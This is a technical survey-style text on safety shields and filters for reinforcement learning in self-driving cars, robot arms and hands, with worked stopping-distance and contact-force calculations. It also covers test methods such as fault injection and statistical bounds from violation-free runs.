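Suppose a car approaches an intersection at 10 metres per second. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 6.25 metres to stop, so when it is 5 metres from the crossing area, it can no longer avoid entering. If the area is 15 metres long, the car needs another 2.45 seconds to clear it completely, while a vehicle on the other road travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 37 metres. The shield therefore has to verify the whole crossing while the car can still stop before it, and a two-second prediction would be too short.

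*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff) describes a shield that checks high-level actions before the car performs them and allows only safe lane changes and safe intersection crossings. The shield deals with collisions at intersections, but other duties, such as making way for an ambulance, each need their own rule. Rules may conflict. For instance, a car may have to cross a solid line to let the ambulance through, so the engineer must also decide which rule takes priority.

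### Wrong perception

A shield can easily account for small measurement errors. If the vehicle ahead could be 1 metre per second slower than measured, the RSS gap grows from 40.4 to 42.8 metres. Misclassifying an object is more dangerous, because the shield uses the object's type to predict its movement. If the perception software mistakes a cyclist riding at 8 metres per second for a pedestrian who can move at only 2, the predicted region extends only a quarter as far as it should. If the software misses the cyclist entirely, the shield has no predicted region for the cyclist and may approve a plan that causes a collision.

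The F1TENTH experiment avoided part of this problem by not classifying objects. Its shield drew a boundary around every point that the laser scanner detected and treated everything inside as an obstacle, so an object that a classifier might have mislabeled would still have counted. On a road, this could serve as a second check that does not depend on the camera software, though the car would sometimes brake unnecessarily for spray or exhaust fumes. It works best for stationary obstacles, since predicting how an object will move still requires an estimate of its speed and some idea of what it is.

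## Shielding a robot arm

A car's shield mostly keeps the car away from other things, but a robot arm's shield has to enforce several kinds of constraint at once. The arm has to touch things to do its job, often next to people, and any part of it, from the elbow to the gripper, can hit something.

| Constraint | Example of a violation | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint limits | A joint turns too far, too fast or with too much torque | Joint readings; for torque, also the masses of the links |
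| Self-collision | The gripper hits the forearm | Joint angles and the shapes of the links |
| Fixed obstacles | The elbow hits a shelf | The same, plus the shape and position of each obstacle |
| People | A moving link hits a hand | The person's measured pose and a bound on human speed |
| Contact force | A tool presses too hard | The arm's effective mass and the stiffness of what it touches |
| Harm to the handled object | A glass slips, cracks or spills | Friction, strength, contents and sometimes a changing shape |

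A shield can check for collisions geometrically. It calculates the position of every link from the joint angles and measures the distance to everything else. For people, it must also account for how far they could move before the arm stops. Contact force and damage to the object depend on properties that can't be measured as distances, so checking them requires a model of the contact or of the object.

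### Stopping before a person arrives

Robot safety standards describe two ways to protect people who share a robot's workspace. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be still before anyone can touch it, which is a form of passive safety. Under power and force limiting, the robot may be moving at contact if the force, pressure or energy stays below a limit for the body part it touches. Thumm and colleagues take both from the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2. Factories usually implement speed and separation monitoring with a light curtain that stops the robot whenever someone steps through it, however far away the arm is.

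Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, replaced the curtain with a shield that calculates how close a person may safely come at each moment. Five decisions a second are enough for the agent to choose where to go next. But a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 40 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds between decisions, so the shield checks 250 times a second.

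1. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent sets a goal for each joint, at most 0.4 radians (23 degrees) from its current position. A planner computes a smooth trajectory to that goal.
2. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield takes the next short piece of this trajectory and appends a braking manoeuvre that follows the same path to a complete stop.
3. It encloses the motion of each link, up to the stop, in a capsule, which is a cylinder with rounded ends.
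4. It encloses every place that each part of the person's body could reach in the same time, at up to 2 metres per second, in capsules of its own.
5. If no robot capsule overlaps a human capsule, the arm executes the next piece and the shield stores the braking manoeuvre. Otherwise the arm executes the braking manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.
6. While the arm brakes, the shield keeps checking, and the arm speeds up again as soon as a check succeeds.

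Capsules make the check fast because two of them overlap only if the distance between their centre lines is no greater than the sum of their radii. One complete check took 0.5 milliseconds on a laptop. Braking along the planned path also keeps the arm from swerving into something else while it stops.

The margin depends mainly on the stopping time. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop and the shield checks every 4 milliseconds, a hand can travel

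$$2\times(0.3+0.004)=0.608\ \text{metres}$$

before the arm is at rest. The shield must keep this distance, plus the measurement error, between the hand and the whole region that the arm sweeps while braking.

An arm can keep working near a person by moving slowly, because a slower arm needs less room. In the simulated arm, a joint could brake at up to 10 rad/s², and the deceleration could build up at 400 rad/s³. From its top speed of 2 rad/s, a joint stops in $2/10+10/400=0.225$ seconds, which gives a margin of 46 centimetres. From 1 rad/s, the margin is only 26 centimetres. Thumm and colleagues put the closest working distance of such methods at about 20 centimetres.

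In the 2022 tests, a simulated six-joint arm worked at a table while a recorded person walked up and used a wrench. With random goals, the unshielded agent had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes, while the shielded agent had none. Both reached the goal in about 65 per cent of episodes. Another 10 per cent of the shielded agent's episodes ended when the recorded person walked into the stationary arm, which speed and separation monitoring permits. The remaining 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

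In another task, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unshielded agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and later in about a quarter of episodes, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded agent learned to move around the person. A collision ended the episode, so the shield probably helped here by letting the agent see what happens after a near miss. A large penalty for collisions did not help the unshielded agent.

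The guarantee assumes that the motion-tracking system detects the person, that its error has a known bound, and that the arm follows its trajectory exactly. It also depends on the assumed human speed. Thumm and Althoff use 2 metres per second from ISO 13855, a standard on approach speeds, while the later framework by Thumm and colleagues uses 1.6 metres per second from the same standard. For a stop of 0.3 seconds, the lower speed reduces the margin from 61 to 49 centimetres, so an engineer should justify the speed for the actual workplace.

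### Allowing harmless contact

An arm that must stop before any possible contact with a person spends much of its time stationary. The 2024 framework keeps the same cycle of planned motion and stored braking but allows contact within the energy limits described earlier. The limit depends on whether the arm could clamp the body part against something, because a clamped hand cannot move away when hit as a free hand does.

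The shield assumes that clamping is possible unless it can rule it out. For a hand between a link and a table, any of these is sufficient:

- The person's hand cannot reach the table in that time.
- The gap between the link and the table stays wider than the hand. The shield uses a hand size that 95 per cent of people do not exceed.
- Every point on the link is moving away from the table. Checking only the closest point would not be enough, because another part of a rotating link may be closing in.

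When body parts could overlap, such as two hands stacked on the table, the shield adds their widths. It also checks for clamping between two links of the arm, unless the arm's design makes this impossible.

For a hand and the arm's effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, the energy limits translate into these speeds:

| Shape that touches the hand | Limit if clamped | Speed | Limit if free | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
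| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.9 J | 0.65 m/s |

An arm with a sharp-edged tool can thus move about four times as fast near a free hand as near one it could clamp. Oddly, the table's limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand harder than a blunt link may. The limits for blunt shapes come from the standard, which sets them for clamped contact, while those for sharp shapes hitting a free hand come from a study of skin injuries. The limits also assume that human skin resembles an animal's dewclaw. They are the weakest part of the argument, since the proof shows only that the arm stays within them.

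In simulation, distinguishing free contact from clamping contributed to the rise in task completion described earlier. With a person working beside it, a real arm using the framework completed 93.7 per cent of the motion it would have made unshielded in the same time, compared with 55.9 per cent under the rule that the arm must stop first. These results were close to the simulated ones even though the person knew about the robot.

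Thumm and colleagues also measured collisions. In 100 clamping tests with a certified force sensor, covering four tool shapes and five body parts, the force never exceeded its limit. They obtained the force limits for sharp tools from the energy limits with the standard's formula

$$F=\sqrt{2KT},$$

where $T$ is the contact energy and $K$ the stiffness of the body part. For free contact, the arm hit a pendulum, and they calculated the energy from how high it swung. The readings stayed below the limit, but this test is less convincing. A pendulum receives all the arm's energy only if the collision is perfectly elastic and the masses match, and the readings at higher speeds suggest that the collision was not elastic.

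Limiting the energy addresses the initial impact but does not stop a motor from continuing to press on a trapped hand, so the arm also needs to react to contact. In the tests, an external force sensor triggered this reaction within 100 milliseconds.

### Joint limits and fixed obstacles

When the obstacles stay still, the shield doesn't have to stop the arm. It can look for another safe motion. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, did this with a quadratic program that finds the joint movement $x$ closest to the proposed movement $a$:

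$$\min_x\ \tfrac12\|x-a\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Gx\le h.$$

Each row of $G$ and $h$ expresses one limit. A joint at angle $\theta$ must satisfy $x\le\theta_{\max}-\theta$, and its speed limit requires $x\le\Delta t\,\dot\theta_{\max}$. Torque limits are also linear in $x$ once the software has computed the arm's mass matrix for its current pose. For a link at distance $d$ from an obstacle, the approach speed must not exceed

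$$\xi\,\frac{d-d_m}{d_M-d_m},$$

where $d_m$ is the minimum distance and $d_M$ the distance at which the constraint switches on. With $\xi=0.2$ m/s, $d_m=2$ centimetres and $d_M=10$ centimetres, a link 6 centimetres away may approach at 0.1 m/s.

This rule alone does not ensure that the state is recoverable. It does not limit the speed of a link just outside the 10-centimetre zone. At 1 m/s, the link would cross almost the whole zone in one of the 0.1-second steps that Pham and colleagues used, and the torque limits might then leave the program without a solution. An engineer has to choose $d_M$ based on the arm's top speed and stopping distance.

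In the 2017 simulations, a six-joint arm learned to reach a target past a floating obstacle. The layer enforced 36 joint limits and 20 collision constraints, and the arm never collided in 7,000 episodes. Without the layer, the agent learned to reach the target but not to avoid collisions, and it needed 5,350 episodes to reach a reward of 700. With the layer, it needed 4,950 episodes when it learned from its own proposals and 3,250 when it learned from both the corrected movements and its own proposals with a penalty. It never learned the task from the corrected movements alone, which agrees with the later benchmark results for on-policy algorithms. The layer added 4 milliseconds per step, but the faster learning more than made up for this.

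On the real arm, the unshielded policy knocked over a balloon and the shielded one reached around it. Thumm and Althoff point out that the layer is formally correct only if the solver finds an exact solution in time. The solver runs for a fixed ten iterations, which is usually enough but not guaranteed to be. They also note that it is hard to write such constraints for people, whose movements are complex and unknown.

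#### Moving only in safe directions

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, avoid solving an optimisation at each step. They change the meaning of the agent's action so that every action is safe. For each constraint $k(s)\le0$, they add a slack variable $\mu\ge0$, which measures the remaining room, and require

$$k(s)+\mu=0.$$

The states and slacks that satisfy this equation form a curved surface, the constraint manifold. The agent may choose only directions that run along this surface, called tangent directions. The controller adds one term to compensate for motion the agent did not choose, such as an obstacle's drift, and another to correct small departures from the surface.

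For a tool at distance $d$ from a wall, $k=-d$, so the slack is simply $\mu=d$. Let the tool approach at speed $u$, and let the slack change at the rate $\beta\mu u_\mu$, where $u_\mu$ is an artificial control. Staying on the surface requires $u+\beta\mu u_\mu=0$. If the agent's action $\alpha$ sets the speed along a tangent direction of unit length, the tool approaches at

$$u=\alpha\,\frac{\beta\mu}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2\mu^2}}.$$

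With $\beta=10$ per metre and a commanded speed of 1 m/s, the tool moves at 0.98 m/s when it is 50 centimetres from the wall, 0.71 m/s at 10 centimetres and 0.10 m/s at 1 centimetre. No action takes it through the wall. A smaller $\beta$ slows the tool earlier, and in one simple 2024 test, a robot with a very small $\beta$ avoided the obstacle but did not reach its target in time. A larger $\beta$ requires faster control because the surface curves more sharply near the boundary.

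The proof requires a known model of the robot and constraints that the motors can satisfy. With bounded disturbances, it limits the size of a violation but does not rule one out. In simulations with moving obstacles, the robot succeeded less often without their exact speeds. With ten obstacles on fixed paths, each up to 1.5 times as fast as the robot, it succeeded in 87 per cent of episodes when given their exact speeds, 58 per cent when it estimated the speeds from noisy positions, and 24 per cent when it treated the obstacles as stationary. With two slow obstacles, the figures were 100, 99 and 87 per cent.

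Liu and colleagues applied the method to a seven-joint arm that plays air hockey, a fast game with deliberate contact. The constraints included 14 limits on joint positions, five on where the tool could go, and two on the heights of the elbow and shoulder. The agent continued to learn on the real arm while the method kept its exploration within the constraints. Earlier versions of the method had run only fully trained policies on real robots.

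#### Safe regions from a collision checker

Someone must write the constraint functions for both of these methods. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, need only a collision checker, which a physics simulator already provides for any arm with a standard description file. At each step, the shield builds a flat-sided safe region around the current joint angles:

1. Start with a box that contains every joint position the arm may reach in one step.
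2. Sample 1,024 positions in the box, plus a few around the proposed movement, and test each for a collision.
3. If few enough of them collide, accept the region. Otherwise search along the line from each colliding position towards the planned movement, find the last free point, and cut off everything beyond it.
4. Repeat up to 12 times.

The shield then applies a ray mask centred on the current joint angles. If the region does not pass the test in time, a fallback controller moves the arm towards the middle of the region, away from the obstacles.

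The guarantee is that, with 99.5 per cent confidence, at most 2 per cent of the actions in an accepted region cause a collision. This limits the chance of collision to 2 per cent per action only if the policy's actions are spread evenly over the region, and a policy that reaches for objects may choose the colliding actions more often. The theorem also requires at least $2\ln(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon\tau^2)$ samples, which is about 2,100 for the listed settings of $\delta=0.005$, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\tau=0.5$, or roughly twice the number used. The proof therefore does not seem to cover the tested configuration, so the evidence for its safety depends more on the experiments.

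In simulation, an arm had to pick a can from a cluttered bin. The comparison method, RAIL, uses reachability analysis with a simplified model of the arm.

| Method | Tasks completed | Time steps in collision | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 73.3% | 31.3% | none |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 22.5% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 54.2% |

The text of the paper gives X-Safe's collision rate as 0.02 per cent of steps, the lower of the two reported figures. Both are far below 2 per cent, but an episode lasted about 1,057 steps, so even the lower rate means an average of about one colliding step every five episodes. X-Safe changed more actions than RAIL because its mask slows the arm whenever an obstacle is near, even if the proposed movement was safe. Its fallback acted in only 4 per cent of steps, but replacing it with a plain stop reduced task completion from 66 to 44 per cent because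 the arm got stuck near obstacles. Stopping is a good fallback near people because they eventually move, but it is a poor one near fixed obstacles such as shelves.

On a real seven-joint arm with an obstacle that was absent during training, the unshielded policy hit something in all 25 runs and completed 52 per cent of them. With the shield, it hit nothing and completed 44 per cent, and successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. In some shielded runs, the policy and the fallback pushed the arm back and forth until time ran out. Zero collisions in 25 runs is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 11 per cent per run. Beaudin and colleagues leave spilled liquids and people in motion to future work.

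### Why intended contact is harder

All these methods avoid contact, slow the robot down for it or leave it out of the calculation. A robot that sands, inserts or grasps must make contact, and a small position error can then cause a large change in force. If the sanding arm presses on a panel with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, each millimetre of error changes the force by 50 newtons, which equals the arm's entire force limit.

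The speed at first touch matters just as much. Substituting the kinetic energy $T=\tfrac12mv^2$ into the standard's force formula gives a peak force of $F=v\sqrt{mK}$. With the effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, the arm can touch this panel at up to 0.11 m/s without exceeding 50 newtons. If the panel could be twenty times as stiff, the shield must use the higher stiffness, which lowers the limit to 0.024 m/s. Robots can probe an unknown surface slowly to measure its stiffness, but the first touch still needs a worst-case bound.

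A robot hand must squeeze hard enough to hold an object and gently enough not to damage it. Suppose two fingers hold a 200-gram fruit that bruises above 4 newtons. The fruit weighs 1.96 newtons, so each finger must press with at least $1.96/(2\mu)$ newtons, where $\mu$ here is the coefficient of friction. With $\mu=0.8$, about 1.2 newtons is enough. If the skin may be wet and $\mu$ as low as 0.2, each finger could need 4.9 newtons, which is above the bruising limit. No grip force is then safe under every condition the model allows, so a hard shield would block the grasp.

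A robot arm often has no safe resting state either. An arm that stops moving may still drop a slipping glass, and a gripper that freezes while crushing an object continues to crush it. Most of the guarantees in this section assume that stopping is safe, so they do not hold in these cases.

The state of a deformable object is also hard to describe. A bag or cable can bend in many ways, and its shape depends on forces that the robot cannot see. Conformance tests compare measurements with the model, but a camera does not measure the liquid inside a closed bag or the tension in a hidden cable. An unseen object is a worse problem because the shield has no prediction for it.

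Engineers can sometimes replace such a constraint with a stricter geometric one. For example, a robot that must not spill a drink can keep the cup upright, as in an earlier test of the constraint-manifold method. This works as long as the geometric constraint prevents the harm, but an upright cup can still spill if the arm accelerates sharply.

### Learned filters for handled objects

Where no such stand-in exists, researchers train a filter on examples of failure. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to let a real arm keep learning after its initial training. A learned model predicts the next few steps under the current policy. If the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over. It has learned from demonstrations how to escape situations that are about to go wrong.

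The tasks on the real arm included pushing an object round a wall, where touching the wall counted as breaking the object. Across 50 training episodes per task, the method reduced failures by 73.1 per cent on average. People had to guide the arm into failures on purpose to provide training examples, and collecting all the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task. In simulation, the arm still failed in about 3,400 episodes during a million training steps on the fragile-object task, which would be acceptable with a foam block but not with glassware.

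Robot hands are a harder test because the object moves within the grasp. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a 16-joint hand to turn and shift a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck into requested positions. Their filter adapts ResSafe, a method developed for humanoids. Instead of judging whether an action is safe, it adds a learned correction $\delta$ to every action and earns, at each step until the object falls,

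$$r=\frac{1}{1+w\|\delta\|^2/16}.$$

The filter therefore earns the most reward by holding the object with the smallest possible corrections. With no correction the reward is 1. A correction of 0.5 on every joint, with $w=0.5$, reduces it to 0.89, which is much better than dropping the object and earning nothing more. The weight $w$ is an input to the network, so an operator can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining it.

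On the real hand, with motion capture to track the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempted goals. The share of goals reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 per cent. With only a depth camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46. The wineglass accounted for 40 of those 46, probably because the camera often gave a poor estimate of its position.

Chuang and colleagues also compared their filter with two learned Hamilton-Jacobi filters, which rely on a safety critic. One switches to a fallback when the critic predicts failure. The other, the design from *Safety with Agency*, makes smaller corrections according to a barrier condition. The simulated test used the rubber duck, with 50 goals in each of 1,024 environments.

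| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop | Average time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
| Learned correction, $w=0.5$ | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |
| Hamilton-Jacobi with barrier, milder setting | 87.4% | 6.6% | 185 s |
| Hamilton-Jacobi with barrier, stricter setting | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
| Hamilton-Jacobi with switching | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |

The learned correction had a similar drop rate to the barrier design, but its rate of reaching goals was about 9 percentage points higher. Chuang and colleagues suggest that this is because drops are hard to foresee. An object that seems firmly held can slip after a barely visible change in finger motion, so a filter that must predict the drop often acts too late. Making small corrections at every step does not require that prediction. The comparison covers only one object, and the filters also used different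 training algorithms, so it does not show that Hamilton-Jacobi methods are worse for robot hands in general.

The filter's corrections are also specific to the situations it was trained on. When the hand was attached to an arm to pick up a duck from a table and set it upright, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. Each object and each task policy needs its own filter.

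### Filters around vision-language-action policies

Many recent arms use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model can attempt many tasks, so nobody can list all the relevant constraints in advance. A filter can still check its movements, as with any other policy.

The simplest filters put a barrier function around the gripper. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two earlier designs that leave the policy unchanged. One prevents collisions, and the other enforces semantic constraints, which are rules that depend on what the objects are, such as not carrying a full cup over a laptop. The paper's own filter is guided by the model's attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of its input affect an action. Such a filter needs less extra perception software, but it could miss an obstacle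 that the policy also ignores.

A shield needs to cover the whole arm, because an elbow can hit a person while the gripper is well clear. *VLPSA* (2026) addresses full-body safety for the arm, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) addresses several links near moving hazards. Giving each link its own barrier adds more constraints that can conflict.

Some constraints are easier to recognise in an image than to write as a formula. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a barrier learned in a latent space, the short list of numbers a network produces by compressing camera images. In a test on a real arm, the task policy always lifted an open bag and spilled its contents. A filter that switched to a fallback reduced the lifting but hardly let the bag move. The learned barrier removed the upward part of the motion and let the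 arm slide the bag along the table. It needed training data that included the task policy's own behaviour to work well with an arm's many-dimensional actions.

A filter trained to prevent spills has not been trained to protect fragile objects. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) therefore tests whether one filter can follow constraints that an operator states in words, including some absent from training. It also tests eleven vision-language models as judges of whether a scene violates the stated constraint. Any mistake by the judge makes the filter enforce the wrong rule.

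A robot arm can use a learned filter to prevent spills and breakage and a geometric shield to avoid hitting people and obstacles. The geometric shield must come last, just before the motors. Otherwise, in trying to save a glass, the learned filter could change a verified movement into one that hits someone's hand.

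## Testing the system and stating what is guaranteed

Every guarantee for a car or a robot arm depends on conditions that can fail even when the shield's software works perfectly. An evaluator has to identify those conditions, measure the system while they hold, then deliberately break them to see how the system fails.

### Auditing the assumptions

For each assumption, the evaluator should ask what in the running system would show that the assumption had failed. The table lists the answers for the example car, which drives towards an obstacle at 20 m/s and relies on braking at 8 m/s².

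| Assumption | Check during operation | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The start state is recoverable | Keep the agent off until the shield finds a safe action | Someone switches the agent on 22 m from a wall. The car needs 25 m and hits it at 6.9 m/s |
| Disturbances stay within their bounds | Compare predicted and measured deceleration | A wet road halves the braking. The shield brakes at 25 m and the car hits the obstacle at 14.1 m/s |
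| Sensing errors stay within their bounds | Compare independent sensors and check the age of each reading | The camera software misses a pedestrian until 15 m away. The car hits the pedestrian at 12.6 m/s |
| The shield meets its deadline | Run a separate timer that triggers the fallback | The solver overruns by 0.1 s while the car holds its speed. Braking starts at 23 m and the impact is at 5.7 m/s |
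| The fallback works | Test the brake pressure and recheck the stored plan | A brake circuit leaks during gentle driving, and nobody finds out until the first emergency stop |

The timer is easy to build and would have prevented the fourth collision. The wet road is harder to detect. If the agent requests gentle braking of 1 m/s², the car slows at that rate on both wet and dry roads, so predicted and measured deceleration agree. They differ only when the car brakes harder than 4 m/s², and by then it is too close to stop. *Physical AI* warns that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid. The car needs other evidence about the road, such as wheel slip or a short brake test, and should assume wet-road braking until it has some.

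If the perception software misses a pedestrian, no check inside the shield can reveal the error. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the perception software needs its own verification. A second sensor helps only if it detects some of the pedestrians the first one misses.

Each monitor also needs a threshold and a response. An alarm about stale camera data protects nobody unless it makes the car slow down.

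### What to measure

The evaluator should run the same scenarios with the shield on, with the shield off (in simulation), and with the fallback controller alone. Each run should record:

- *Violations*, with their severity, such as the speed at impact.
- *The intervention rate*, with the size of the corrections. Rates for masks need a separate definition, because a masked agent never proposes an unsafe action. Krasowski and colleagues compared the average size of the safe action set with its size at the system's resting point, so their figures for masks and for replacement measure different things.
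- *Fallback use*, with separate counts for missed deadlines and for projections that found no solution.
- *Task success*.
- *The longest computing time*, measured on the computer that will run the shield and in the most crowded scenes. Even this is only the longest time observed, and a later step may take longer.

Test results for a safety filter are hard to interpret without a count of how often the filter found no solution. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, saw repeated "No Solution" messages from filters on a simulated humanoid but did not measure how often they occurred, so readers cannot tell how many of the collisions happened because a filter found no solution and how many because its solution was wrong.

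An early cruise-control experiment shows why task success and the fallback-only run matter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) trained a car to follow another and tested it from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, the unshielded policy crashed from 10,492 of them and the shielded policy from none. But the shielded car fell behind from 12,375 states and followed steadily from only 473. Fulton and Platzer write that the shield made the car fall behind less often, but their table shows an increase from 2,284 to 12,375. A controller that always braked would also have had no crashes, so the crash count alone can't be used to judge what the agent contributed.

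Task success does not establish that a system is safe. In the lava test by Pranger and Könighofer, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the constraint throughout training.

### How little zero violations proves

If each episode has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

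$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 clean episodes, the bound is about 0.3 per cent, or one violation in 333 episodes. After 15 clean episodes, the number in each evaluation by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, it is 18 per cent. Supporting a claim of at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean episodes, and more if any violation occurs:

| Violations observed | Episodes needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
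|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |

At 40 seconds each, 300,000 episodes take 139 days of continuous driving. A simulator can run them much faster, but the bound then applies to the simulator.

The episodes must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. If an evaluator makes 1,000 episodes by slightly varying ten recorded scenes, they may provide little more evidence than ten episodes, for which the bound is 26 per cent. The evaluator must start counting again after any change to the agent or the shield, unless a proof shows that the change cannot affect safety.

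Tests of a shield with a safety proof are more useful for checking the proof's assumptions than for estimating the collision rate. If the proof is correct and the software implements it correctly, a violation can happen only in an episode where an assumption failed. A single violation when every assumption held therefore means there is an error in the proof or the software, even if many earlier episodes had no violations.

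### Injecting faults

Tests within the assumptions don't show how badly the system fails outside them. To find out, the evaluator adds one fault at a time, increases it in steps, and records the severity of the result. For the car, weaker brakes give these impact speeds if the shield lets it drive at 20 metres per second right up to the calculated stopping distance:

| Actual braking | Shield assumes 8 m/s² | Shield assumes 6 m/s² |
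|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | stops in time | stops in time |
| 7.5 m/s² | 5.0 m/s | stops in time |
| 7 m/s² | 7.1 m/s | stops in time |
| 6 m/s² | 10.0 m/s | stops in time |
| 4 m/s² | 14.1 m/s | 11.5 m/s |

Losing only 6 per cent of the braking turns a safe stop into a collision at 18 kilometres per hour. A safety margin allows a larger loss before collisions begin, but beyond that point the impact speed still rises quickly.

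Ghosh and colleagues injected faults into the filters of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid by corrupting only the distances that the filters received. The simulated world stayed the same, so any extra collisions came from the corrupted distances. In a separate test, they added more obstacles. The table gives the number of time steps in collision.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
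|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

Three of these filters looked equally safe with five obstacles, but with 30, one of them spent almost seven times as many steps in collision as another. The ranking also changed with the type of fault. The potential-field filter did much worse when the distance data was noisy but had the fewest collisions when the data arrived late, so an evaluator cannot use a noise test to predict the effect of delay.

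The study covers one task and few runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The sliding-mode filter's count even fell when the number of obstacles doubled, which may be chance. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that later tests also include conflicting constraints and measure how long a robot takes to recover from an unsafe event. For each injected fault, tests should also record whether the monitors raised an alarm and how much time it left to respond.

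### Shielding a partly observed state

Sensors may leave something important unknown, such as which side of a corridor has a hole. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built a shield for this case that tracks every state consistent with the observations:

1. Start with the set of all states the system could be in.
2. After each action, collect every state that the model allows from any member of the set.
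3. Remove the states that could not have produced the new observation.
4. Allow an action only if every set that could result from it is still safe, meaning that some policy based on the observations can avoid a violation from all its members.

In the earlier grid model, suppose the car has a speed of 2 and its sensor shows that the gap to the wall is 2 or 3 cells. Holding speed is safe with a gap of 3 but not with a gap of 2, so the shield allows only braking. The car then has a speed of 1 and a gap of 1 or 2. If the sensor again shows "2 or 3", the gap must be 2.

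A shield must consider all possible states together, because a robot may have a safe move in each state but no move that is safe in all of them. Suppose a robot that cannot stop is in a corridor, heading for a hole on either the left or the right. It could steer away if it knew which side the hole was on, but no single move is safe in both cases. The shield must therefore keep the robot out of the corridor until it has located the hole. In one of the test games, the shield blocked two moves and the agent responded by scanning its surroundings, which reduces the number of possible states.

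The shield needs no transition probabilities. To guarantee that the agent avoids forbidden states, the model must contain every transition that can really happen. Extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. To also guarantee that the agent never enters a state from which it cannot reach its goal, the model must contain those real transitions and no others.

The 2023 tests used six grid worlds. The table gives violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six.

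| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Gradually removing the shield taught the agents to avoid most violations, but not all. Giving an agent the set of possible current states without a shield did not make it safe either, because the set does not show what an action will lead to.

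The number of possible sets of states doubles with each state added to the model. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) therefore builds the shield from connected parts, each with a limit on how many states it tracks.

If a neural classifier could produce any label in any state, however rarely, no label would rule out a state and the set of possible states would stay large. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found that this can make the 2023 shield too cautious to use. They estimate from labelled data how often the classifier makes each error, put a confidence interval around each rate, and use the intervals to calculate a range for the probability of each state. Their shield allows an action only if its probability of being safe stays above a threshold throughout these ranges.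 If the probability that the car's gap is 2 lies between 5 and 12 per cent, holding speed is safe with a probability of at least 88 per cent, so the shield would allow it with a threshold of 85 per cent but not 95 per cent.

The resulting guarantee covers a limited number of steps and assumes known dynamics and a finite model. It still holds if the policy changes, because the error rates apply to each state separately, however often the agent visits it. The guarantee no longer applies if fog pushes the error rates outside their intervals. In the four simulated benchmarks, the version with a proof was too slow for the largest models, and a faster sampling-based version lacks the same proof.

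### Detecting that the model no longer fits

Conformance checking compares a model with recordings before deployment, and a runtime model monitor makes a similar comparison at every step of operation. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) showed in *ModelPlex* how to derive such monitors from a safety proof, and how to prove that the safety result applies to the current run as long as the checks pass. Fulton and Platzer's 2018 cruise control used two monitors. The controller monitor acts as the shield by checking whether the proof covers an action. The model monitor checks afterwards whether the model could have produced the observed change.

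For example, if full braking in the model slows the car at 7.4 to 8.3 m/s², its speed must fall by 0.74 to 0.83 m/s in a tenth of a second. If it falls by only 0.4 m/s, the proof no longer applies. Measurement error makes smaller deviations harder to detect. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the monitor must accept any drop from 0.54 to 1.03 m/s, so braking at 6.5 m/s² passes. After half a second, the accepted range is 3.5 to 4.35 m/s, and the actual drop of 3.25 m/s triggers the alarm, by which time the car has travelled about 9 metres.

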